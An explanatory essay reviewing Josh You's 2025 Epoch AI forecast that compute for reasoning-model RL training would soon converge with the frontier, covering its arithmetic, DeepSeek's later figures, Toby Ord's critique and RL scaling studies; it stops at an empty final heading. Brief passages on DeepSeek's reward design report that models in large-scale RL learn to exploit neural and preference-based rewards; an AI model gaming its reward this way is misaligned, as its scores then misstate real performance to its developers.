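# Josh You's 2025 forecast of how far reasoning models can scale

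## What the post claimed and the background to it

In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *How far can reasoning models scale?*, a short essay by Josh You on the newest stage in training AI language models. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them to do this well by having them practise on difficult problems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just increased the computing power used for this practice tenfold in about four months. Josh You forecast that such growth could not last long. At that pace, the practice stage would soon use as much computing power as the largest existing training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as those runs did, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

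The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter of short, fairly opinionated commentary. Its posts give their authors' views, not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole, so the forecast is You's own. He collects and analyses data on AI systems for Epoch AI, and in much of the essay he tries to derive usable numbers from limited public information.

### Two stages of training

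Training a language model begins with pre-training, historically by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Developers had used RL on language models for some years, mainly to make them helpful and polite. In 2024, several developers began using it to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

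The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the most open account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On maths problems, the model is rewarded for a correct final answer, which it must put in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule can check it. It gets a second, equally weighted reward for keeping its reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek chose not to score reasoning tasks with a neural network because it had found that models in large-scale RL learn to exploit such scoring, getting higher scores without doing the task better.

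Ege Erdil, also of Epoch AI, described the training loop in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes a group of answers to each question in a batch, and every answer gets a score. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then changes the model's parameters to make answers with high results more likely and those with low results less likely, and the loop starts again.

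Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at one problem and gets 16 right, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 64 attempts fail, every score is the same and the software can't use the group to improve the model. This is one reason RL comes after pre-training. Erdil points out that RL works much better on a model that is already good, because a weak one rarely earns a reward.

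In this loop, DeepSeek rewarded the answer and the format but did not prescribe how the model should reason. The model's responses grew longer during training as longer reasoning earned more reward.

OpenAI had released the first such model, an early version of o1 called o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and described the work in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that o1 kept improving with more RL during training and, separately, with more time spent reasoning on each question. The extra reasoning time uses inference compute, which is needed again for every answer. You's forecast concerns the compute used once, during the RL stage, which he called "reasoning training".

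The full o1 followed on 17 December 2024 and its successor, o3, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates (there was no o2). When it launched o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and reasoning time by "an additional order of magnitude" and still saw clear gains. It described this as scaling up RL the way pre-training had been scaled up earlier.

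Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The figure 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e26 is two orders of magnitude above 1e24. The largest training runs at any given date make up the compute frontier, which stood a little above 1e26 FLOP in May 2025. The first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released that February. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* had summarized the recent growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year, and Josh You used about 4.

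### A cheap stage with room to grow

Reasoning training started out cheap. Erdil estimated that the RL behind DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly level with o1 on benchmarks, cost about $1 million in computing time, on top of about $5 million for pre-training. American developers were often spending tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that spending on the RL stage was still "small for all players", and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and then billions. Amodei described a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model. He expected it to pass quickly as everyone scaled up this training.

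In early 2025 it was natural to conclude that large improvements were near, and Barnett (2025) did so in another *Gradient Updates* post, *The promise of reasoning models*. He was struck by how well RL had worked with so little compute. DeepSeek's results improved with more training much as pre-training results do, so he expected far better results soon, as developers scaled up RL by "another few orders of magnitude". He thought the gains would be greatest on what he called pure reasoning tasks, which have right answers that are easy to check. Easy checking matters because RL needs a great many scored attempts. A robot arm loading a dishwasher may take minutes per attempt, while a proof checker can quickly work through thousands of candidate proofs.

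Barnett thought there was about a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would outdo top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. He meant that, given any mathematical statement, it could find a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. He was much less hopeful about most paid work. His example was video editing, where little is written down about what makes a good cut, and feedback on each decision is slow and expensive.

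However, OpenAI used up one of these "few orders of magnitude" between o1 and o3. Barnett's argument explains why the early gains should be large, but not what happens after them. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling its new method differed substantially from those on pre-training, and that it was still investigating them. By May 2025, others were raising the question too. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, listed among its open questions whether progress would slow substantially once RL caught up with the available compute.

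### Why a share can outgrow its budget only for a time

The core of You's argument holds for any compute budget. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute, 99 for pre-training and 1 for RL. Increasing RL compute tenfold brings the total to 109, which the developer can easily absorb. A second tenfold increase takes RL to 100 units and the total to 199, nearly twice the original amount. A third takes RL to 1,000 and the total to 1,099, so the same tenfold increase in RL that first added 9% to the total now multiplies it by more than five.

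If total compute stays at 100 units and RL displaces pre-training, raising RL's share from 1% to 50% increases RL compute fiftyfold. That increase can't be repeated, because RL compute could then at most double, which would leave none for pre-training.

In real life the total grows as well. Write R for the compute spent on RL, T for total training compute and s for the share that goes to RL:

R = s × T

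Over any period, the growth factor of RL compute (R) is the growth factor of its share of total compute (s) multiplied by that of the total (T). Since s cannot exceed 1, a share that starts at 1% can contribute at most a factor of 100, however fast it rises. If the total grows fourfold in a year while the share climbs from 1% to 50%, RL compute rises 200-fold. If the total grows fourfold again the next year and the share holds steady, RL compute rises only fourfold, even though the developer may be just as keen on RL as before and may be spending far more on it.

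How much further reasoning training can grow depends on the total it is measured against. DeepSeek's RL stage used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training, which leaves room for a few more doublings at best on that budget. But DeepSeek's whole run was small next to the largest American ones, so a richer company could scale the same recipe much further. Josh You therefore measured the room for growth against the compute frontier rather than the budget of any one model. From here on, "convergence" means the point at which reasoning training reaches the frontier and can no longer grow faster than it.

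### Three claims and how sure You was of each

You's forecast contains three claims, and he held them with quite different degrees of confidence.

Josh You was most confident that growth must slow at the frontier. He wrote without hedging that when reasoning training gets there, "the scaling rate will slow and converge with the overall growth rate". His confidence seems fair, since the claim is little more than the arithmetic above applied to the largest training runs. The claim could be wrong if growth at the frontier sped up, for example because reasoning training proved so valuable that companies raised their total spending much faster than before. Barnett had considered whether reasoning models would upset the underlying trends in compute scaling and did not expect them to, though he called part of his reasoning speculative. Josh You took the fourfold trend as given. He was more cautious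 about the practical consequence, writing that there was room to scale reasoning training further but that it was "unlikely" that OpenAI or its competitors could do so by many orders of magnitude.

The timing was much less certain. Convergence would come "before long, perhaps within a year", but only if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months. Later in the post, Josh You added that this growth could slow within a year or so if reasoning training was less than about three orders of magnitude below the frontier. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it was that close, because OpenAI had published no absolute figure for o1 or o3, so Josh You had to estimate the gap from other companies' models.

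The date can therefore be wrong even if the first claim is right. If OpenAI had followed o3 with smaller increases in training compute, reasoning training would have taken longer to reach the frontier, but the same limit would have applied once it did. Growth could also slow well before convergence for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of good problems to train on. That would look like the slowdown You predicted, but it wouldn't be evidence for his explanation.

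The third claim, that progress in reasoning models "may slow down after this point as well", is the weakest, and Josh You worded it cautiously. The first two claims are about amounts of compute, but this one also assumes that rapid growth in compute was a main cause of the rapid improvement from o1 to o3. He thought this plausible. OpenAI and DeepSeek had published curves in which accuracy, at least in maths and coding, rose with each multiplication of RL compute in roughly the way it does in pre-training. But he knew of no rigorous study of the relationship, and he allowed that most of the progress so far might have come from better data or algorithms. In that case, reasoning models could keep improving quickly after growth in compute slowed.

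In May 2025, Josh You thought it "very likely" that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capabilities. This was partly because researchers at OpenAI, and Amodei at Anthropic, were confident of further rapid gains and had direct knowledge of the models then in development. They also had products to sell, so their optimism alone would be weak evidence. Josh You's own estimates also suggested there was room to scale, since they put the reasoning training of o1, and most likely of o3, below the scale of the largest training runs.

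Josh You thought progress could even accelerate in the near term, with "both dramatic and rapid improvements over the next few scale-ups". He expected the growth of reasoning training to slow after that, from tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, to fourfold a year after convergence. At that pace, it would still grow sixteenfold in two years.

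## How the forecast was calculated and what it assumed

Forecasting when reasoning training will converge with the compute frontier requires the current compute and growth rate of both. In May 2025, the frontier figures were fairly reliable, but there was very little information about reasoning training.

### The growth rate

The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 appears on a chart of AIME scores against training compute, which OpenAI showed in its o3 launch livestream. The presenters didn't explain the horizontal axis, so it could in principle measure all training compute, not just the RL stage. If so, the chart wouldn't show how fast RL compute was catching up with the total.

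Josh You read the axis as RL compute, for good reasons. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it scores around 25%. If the axis measured total compute and o3's total was 1e26 FLOP, that early o1 would have used 1e22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It would still have solved twice the share of AIME problems that GPT-4o did. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pre-training missing, which makes little sense. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also treats the step from o1 to o3 as a more than tenfold increase in RL compute, and reports a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

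The "every few months" part is less certain. Four months is the time between the releases of the full o1 and o3, and release dates are only a loose guide to when the models were trained. OpenAI released o1-preview seven months before o3, and it had announced o3 by January 2025, well before releasing it. The real interval could therefore be longer or shorter than four months. In a footnote, Josh You used a range of three to five months.

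### The starting level

For the amount of compute, Josh You took DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1 and adopted Erdil's estimate for its RL stage, about 6e23 FLOP. Erdil had got there by counting tokens. He assumed 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions in each step, 64 answers to each question and 4,000 tokens in an average answer:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Erdil allowed 8 operations per parameter, half of them for writing the token and half for adjusting the model afterwards:

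2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6e23 FLOP

Erdil took the number of steps and the length of the answers from DeepSeek's graphs. He guessed the figures of 1,024 and 64 based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and named them as his biggest source of uncertainty.

Even if the compute estimate for R1 were exact, o1 could have used more or less. o1 is probably larger, since it costs much more to run, and a larger model needs more compute for the same number of tokens. DeepSeek had more reason to use compute efficiently because it had fewer chips, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and may have had the more efficient method.

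Amodei's essay offers a rough cross-check. Amodei thought that R1 and o1 were "at similar scale", and his example of a company spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million can be converted into FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3e24 FLOP and $6 million of computing time to train. At that price, $1 million buys about 5e23 FLOP, close to Erdil's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because Josh You couldn't tell whether Amodei had a particular model in mind, and Amodei could only guess at what other companies had spent. Josh You put more weight on Amodei's statement that companies were now working towards spending hundreds of millions of dollars. About $200 million buys 1e26 FLOP, so by Amodei's account reasoning training was still well short of the frontier.

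Two other developers had published enough for an estimate. The chipmaker Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra on a model from Meta, and *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives the length of its RL stage as about 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming that the chips achieved 30% of that speed, Josh You calculated:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP

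Nvidia generated the answers in 8-bit arithmetic, which can run twice as fast, so the true figure could be up to twice as high. Either way, it is under 1% of the 4e25 FLOP that Meta had used for the original model.

Microsoft's model is far smaller. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), its RL stage, which strictly belongs to a version called Phi-4-reasoning-plus, ran for 90 steps with 64 problems a step and 8 answers to each problem. That makes 46,080 answers. Josh You judged from a graph that an average answer was about 10,000 tokens long, which gives 460 million tokens. Using the common rule of 6 operations per parameter and token, and the model's 14 billion parameters, he got:

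6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4e19 FLOP

The guess about answer length can't be wrong by enough to matter, because the total would still be only 1.2e20 if every answer had run to the maximum of about 31,000 tokens.

So Nvidia's RL stage used several thousand times as much compute as Microsoft's. Both models still had impressive benchmark scores, because neither needed RL to learn how to reason. Both companies first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and they generated many of the examples with other reasoning models, a method called distillation. Nvidia's data included about 3.9 million reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and by the end of this stage Llama-Nemotron Ultra already came close to R1. Microsoft generated examples with OpenAI's o3-mini, and its supervised stage covered 16 billion tokens, about 35 times as many as its RL stage.

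OpenAI presumably had no stronger reasoning model to imitate when it trained o1, so it had to use RL to develop abilities that Nvidia and Microsoft got from teacher models. A small RL stage in a distilled model is therefore weak evidence about o3's. *Llama-Nemotron* supports this, because distillation alone could not lift the model above R1 and Nvidia used large-scale RL to surpass it.

Josh You used these models to set a rough lower limit on the compute used for reasoning training. Two developers had already used more than 1e23 FLOP on RL, and OpenAI could well have used more. He concluded that reasoning training was below the frontier of 1e26 FLOP, but probably not by many orders of magnitude.

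### Rebuilding the date

The post has a chart of a possible trajectory but no formula. The following is a reconstruction from its inputs. If reasoning training and the frontier each grow at a steady rate, the time until they meet is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it closes:

years to convergence = log10(frontier / RL compute) / (RL growth − frontier growth)

The gap between 6e23 and 1e26 FLOP is a factor of 167, or 2.22 orders of magnitude. Tenfold growth every four months is 3 orders of magnitude a year, and fourfold growth a year is 0.60, so the gap closes by 2.40 orders of magnitude a year. Convergence therefore takes 0.93 years, or about 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

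The table gives the result for other inputs, in months.

| RL compute grows tenfold every | RL at 6e24, frontier at 1e26 | RL at 6e23, frontier at 1e26 | RL at 6e23, frontier at 5e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 months | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 months | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 7 months | 13 | 24 | 32 |
| 12 months | 37 | 67 | 88 |

The middle column matches the footnote in which Josh You expected convergence "by 2026", if that means some time during 2026. There he assumed that the best reasoning models were then near R1. Elsewhere in the post he compared R1 with o1, and o3 had ten times o1's compute. If o1 used about as much compute as R1, o3 was already at 6e24 FLOP, as in the column to the left, and convergence was only about six months away.

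These dates are surprisingly close together, given that nobody outside OpenAI knew the starting level. At the four-month pace, a tenfold error in that level moves the date by only five months, because reasoning training grows tenfold in four months and needs one more month to catch up with the frontier, which is also growing. The exact definition of convergence hardly matters either. If growth is already constrained when RL takes up half of the largest runs, rather than all of them, the date is about six weeks earlier. If the frontier grows 4.4-fold a year, the average since 2010 according to Epoch AI, instead of fourfold, the date is about six days later. The forecast's main strength is that Josh You could be badly wrong about o3's compute and still be nearly right about when growth would slow.

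Josh You's forecast date for convergence depends mainly on a growth rate taken from one pair of models, o1-preview and o3. If RL compute grows tenfold every seven months, the interval between those two models, convergence with the frontier takes two years. If it grows tenfold a year, still more than twice as fast as the frontier, convergence takes over five years, and at fourfold a year it never happens.

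The forecast also depended on that pace continuing for nearly three more tenfold increases in compute. At DeepSeek's prices, going from 6e23 to 6e24 FLOP adds about $11 million to the cost of a model, a small sum for OpenAI. By the time of convergence at the four-month pace, the frontier would have moved to about 3.6e26 FLOP, and an RL stage of that size would cost around $700 million. A company can decide on the first increase quickly, but the last would take up a large part of its chips for months, so the fast growth might well have slowed before reaching the frontier. However, spending on this scale was at least within the plans that Amodei had described.

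### What DeepSeek disclosed later

In September 2025, four months after the forecast, DeepSeek published its own figures for R1 in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They were the first it had released, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025).

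The 6e23 FLOP that Josh You used for R1 was Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero alone. DeepSeek made R1-Zero first, by applying RL directly to the V3 base model. To produce R1, it went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a small set of readable examples, some of them cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, and ran further RL.

R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000 and creating fine-tuning data took 5,000, for a total of 147,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $294,000, compared with Erdil's estimate of about $1 million. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2,664,000 chip-hours. R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as many, or 3.75% with the rounded 100,000 hours that Khatri and colleagues use. All three items together come to 5.5% of pre-training, far below the 20% in the forecast.

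The hours also rule out Erdil's estimate of 6e23 FLOP. He put the top speed of an H800 at 1.5e15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Running constantly at that speed, the chips would do only 5.5e23 FLOP in 101,000 hours. If they ran at 23% of top speed, as he calculated for pre-training, R1-Zero used about 1.3e23 FLOP.

Erdil's main error was his guess about the batches. *DeepSeek-R1* now gives 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 answers to each question, or 5.3 million answers. His assumptions implied 524 million, about 100 times as many. With his other assumptions unchanged, the true number of answers would take only about 6e21 FLOP, much less than the chip-hours imply. Answers longer than 4,000 tokens would close part of the gap. The rest is probably because the chips did far less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pre-training.

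Chip-hours are the more natural measure here, because RL takes chip time away from other training. Starting from 1.3e23 FLOP, convergence at the four-month pace takes about 14 and a half months, three and a half months longer than before. Starting from 6e21, it takes about 21 months. So if the old estimate was five times too high, the forecast moves from spring to summer 2026, and if it was 100 times too high, the forecast moves to early 2027. This assumes that the RL compute for OpenAI's models was as far below the old estimate as R1-Zero's was, which can't be determined from DeepSeek's figures.

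### Doubts that Josh You raised himself

The formula treats compute as the only limit, but RL also needs suitable problems. Josh You warned that developers might not be able to find, write or generate enough of them. Suitable problems also become scarcer as models improve, because a problem that a model always solves is as useless for RL as one it never solves. For example, before training Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia had a smaller model try each question eight times and threw out those it got right at least 75% of the time. A lasting shortage would delay convergence past the formula's estimate, or prevent it.

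It was also "highly uncertain" how well reasoning training would carry over to fuzzier work outside mathematics and code. One obstacle is that a model can learn to exploit rewards based on human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used such rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last RL stage, because using them for more steps could lead to this problem. If reasoning training works only where answers are easy to check, companies have less reason to spend a whole frontier budget on it.

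The forecast counted only the final training run and left out research overhead. Developers may have to run many experiments in parallel to find out which problems and rewards work. Josh You expected this overhead to shrink somewhat as the method matured, but if it persisted, reasoning models might not scale as far as expected. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* later showed that this concern was real. If RL needs five times as much experimentation per unit of final training as pre-training does, the largest RL run developers can do is five times smaller, and at the four-month pace reasoning training reaches its limit three and a half months sooner.

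Josh You focused on RL because he thought it was probably the main driver of progress at the frontier, but he wasn't too sure of that, and he didn't know how OpenAI measured the compute on its chart. For a model like Phi-4-reasoning, counting supervised fine-tuning as well as RL makes the reasoning training compute about 35 times larger, and that still leaves out the compute Microsoft used to generate the fine-tuning examples with o3-mini.

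Finally, he questioned whether compute, rather than better data or algorithms, had produced most of the gains so far. Microsoft's model lends some support to this doubt. After careful fine-tuning on good examples, 90 steps of RL raised its AIME score by more than 10%, with less than a thousandth of the compute that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

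## What slower compute growth would mean for progress

Slower growth in RL compute would slow progress only to the extent that progress came from scaling that compute. Josh You didn't know how much of it did, so he wrote only that progress "may" slow after convergence.

Some coverage of the forecast lost this caution. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* is a close summary that keeps the doubts about data and research costs. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) quotes the sentence with "may", but its headline uses "will". The Lowdown Blog's *AI Reasoning Model Gains May Slow By 2026 Due To Costs, Computing* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch report, reports that "performance gains" from RL grow tenfold every three to five months, but Josh You meant compute. This mistake is worse than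 TechRepublic's because a tenfold increase in compute improves performance by far less than tenfold.

An academic paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), also stated the claim more strongly than Josh You did. The paper argues that models with small budgets will catch up with the largest ones because returns to compute diminish. In a passage about inference compute, it cites You as projecting that progress in reasoning models will "slow significantly". His forecast was about training compute, and he didn't estimate how large the slowdown would be.

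### How large a slowdown the curves imply

The effect of slower compute growth can be roughly estimated if returns to RL compute are log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a score. Josh You thought OpenAI's curves looked log-linear. On the chart from the o3 launch, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, a gain of about 15.5 points per tenfold increase. If RL compute kept growing 1,000-fold a year, as it did from o1 to o3, the score would rise by about 46 points a year. If it grew fourfold a year, the score would rise by about 9.

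An exam score can't rise by 46 points a year for long, but the ratio is the same for any log-linear measure. After convergence, RL compute contributes about a fifth as much to progress each year as it did before. If returns stay log-linear, the third claim is therefore nearly as likely to be true as the first for the part of progress that comes from RL compute. How much total progress slows depends on how large that part was.

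Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached a similar view in the same month. He guessed that the RL for o3 had taken about as much chip time as the pre-training of GPT-4, so companies could scale RL around 30-fold with the compute they already had. At the o1-to-o3 pace, that would take about six months. He expected frontier compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year, from 2.6 times more spending and 1.35 times more compute per dollar. He also expected roughly log-linear returns for at least two or three more orders of magnitude, but thought progress might still slow once RL had caught up with the available compute. His agreement adds less support to Josh You's forecast than an independent estimate would, because both relied on the same OpenAI chart and Epoch AI's compute trend.

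### Ord's case that RL compute was a poor bargain

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic. He thinks RL compute gave poor returns from the start and seemed worthwhile only because developers were using so little of it.

Ord's evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI had removed the numbers from that axis, but Ord could tell that each chart covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or 10,000 times more compute where inference needs 100 times more. The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. At 33 points per hundredfold increase,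 going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times more RL compute, and on the o3 chart it takes about 7,400 times more.

Ord then checked this against later models. Since o3 had ten times the RL compute of o1, it should perform about as well as o1 does with three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's comparison of the two fits that. On two other benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance. That would fit if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3, but OpenAI hasn't said it did, so the second check adds little.

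Next he brought in pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Ord cites two earlier estimates that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training. Three orders of magnitude of inference correspond to six of RL, so:

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 chips, and it would need a million data centres of that size. Ord thought the leading companies might manage one more tenfold increase before reaching "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

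The remaining option is to scale inference, where a model that reasons ten times longer costs ten times more per answer. Ord therefore expected most future gains from this method to make the models more expensive to use.

Josh You had already disagreed with an earlier version of this argument. According to Ord's reply to a reader, Josh You thought the longer reasoning was a one-off rise in the number of tokens and that further gains would come from scaling RL. Ord believed his charts were clear evidence against this view. They do suggest that a tenfold increase in RL brings only a modest gain at a fixed number of tokens. But o3 beats o1 at equal length, as Josh You's view requires, and knowing how much extra inference would match a given increase in RL can't settle whether models will keep using more tokens.

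Later figures support Josh You's view for tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, reports that in April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December. For tasks that models could not do before at any output length, the reply is closer to Ord's view, because RL makes these tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.

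### Replies to Ord

Ord's exchange rates treat RL and inference as substitutes. One reader objected that extra inference stops helping beyond some limit, and that RL raises this limit. If the exchange rate always held, xAI could let the pre-RL version of Grok 4 reason 100 times longer and match the finished model. Ord agreed that most of RL's benefit comes from the longer reasoning it makes possible, but replied that someone then has to pay for that reasoning.

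The reader expected customers to pay much more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought this was more plausible in areas such as coding than for consumers, who he said might go from paying about $1 a day to $10, but not to $1,000. He also conceded that his essay's line about perhaps having lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence was "a bit stronger than I intended". He still thinks progress will slow, but his main claim is that growth in compute will contribute less to progress than it used to.

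Another reader found a gap in the theory. Ord had connected the poor returns to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, since a long answer earns only a single score. By his estimate, RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. But a constant handicap doesn't make a curve any flatter. If RL always needs k times as much compute C for the same score, then:

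score = a + b × log(C / k) = (a − b × log k) + b × log C

The whole line moves, and its slope b stays the same. For the slope to fall, the handicap has to grow during training.

Compute per training step probably does grow somewhat, because answers get longer. Ord noted that DeepSeek-R1's answers grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 training steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. That would halve the slope. For Ord's estimate to hold, RL's slope must be a third of pre-training's, so longer answers would explain part of the difference. The reader guessed that the true disadvantage was a factor of 1.5 to 2, partly because developers would spend more on better problems once RL compute was no longer cheap.

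This correction has a larger effect than it seems to, because the factor is an exponent. The table shows the increase in RL compute that would match 100 times more pre-training, and how long that increase would take at the two growth rates in Josh You's forecast.

| Exponent | RL increase needed | At tenfold every four months | At fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000× | 2 years | 10 years |
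| 2 | 10,000× | 16 months | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000× | 1 year | 5 years |

Ord's millionfold figure therefore depends heavily on the slope of the RL curve. If developers made the curve twice as steep, a thousandfold increase would be enough. Epoch AI replies that the slopes come from a handful of dots on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that a better algorithm can change them a great deal. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the cost. However, the slowdown at convergence is fivefold in every row, so Josh You's claim doesn't depend on who is right about the slope.

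A poor exchange rate also matters less where RL is the only option. As a third reader pointed out, some skills can't be learned from existing text, and good text may run out between 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP of pre-training. Even if it made sense to spend only 5% of the budget on RL for skills that either pre-training or RL can teach, developers might spend 70% on it to teach the skills that only RL can. RL would still be expensive, as Ord said, but companies would have good reason to keep paying for it.

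A commenter named Peter made the most useful objection about the cost of inference. Developers can filter the good answers from a long, costly run and train the next model on them, so they pay for the run once instead of repeatedly. Epoch AI estimates that the overall cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five to tenfold a year. In the FrontierMath example, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is at the low end of that range. Epoch AI warns that the trend may make small models look better than they are, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Falling costs are a good reason to doubt that today's abilities will stay expensive, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast the best models will improve.

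### Whether returns to RL compute level off

All of this assumes the log-linear curve holds. In May 2025 Josh You knew of no rigorous scaling laws for RL. Later that year, Khatri and colleagues published the first large systematic study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

In most of their runs they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of these and regularly measured how often the model solved them. To the results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

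R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling was 0.645. With their fitted values (a C_mid of about 10,900 hours and a B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. A further tenfold increase in compute would add only about 2% of the possible gain. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same early data, it put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem.

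The middle of an S-curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so the curves Josh You saw could be the middle of one. Ord presumed they were. If so, returns to RL could diminish for a particular model even while its developer still had plenty of compute.

But the equation assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and developers change both. The standard recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers raised it to 0.645, and switching to a larger model raised it to 0.71. The larger model also overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted ceilings are right, no amount of extra compute would have taken the lower-precision method past 0.52. These results are good evidence for Josh You's caveat that better algorithms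 could sustain progress, although many of the other changes Khatri and colleagues tried affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a curve with no ceiling to results from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In their formula, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Larger models learn more efficiently, but this advantage levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Tan and colleagues describe a stretch of rapid improvement, where Khatri and colleagues found that a power law can miss a later ceiling.

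Tan and colleagues also tested two of Josh You's concerns. Models could be trained on the same problems up to 25 times with no significant harm, so a shortage of problems may be less of a constraint than he feared. However, RL on mathematics barely improved the models at coding or science, and it made the larger ones worse at logic puzzles. If this holds for the biggest models, developers will have to run RL separately in each domain, and a given amount of compute will produce less progress.

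### How much of the progress came from compute

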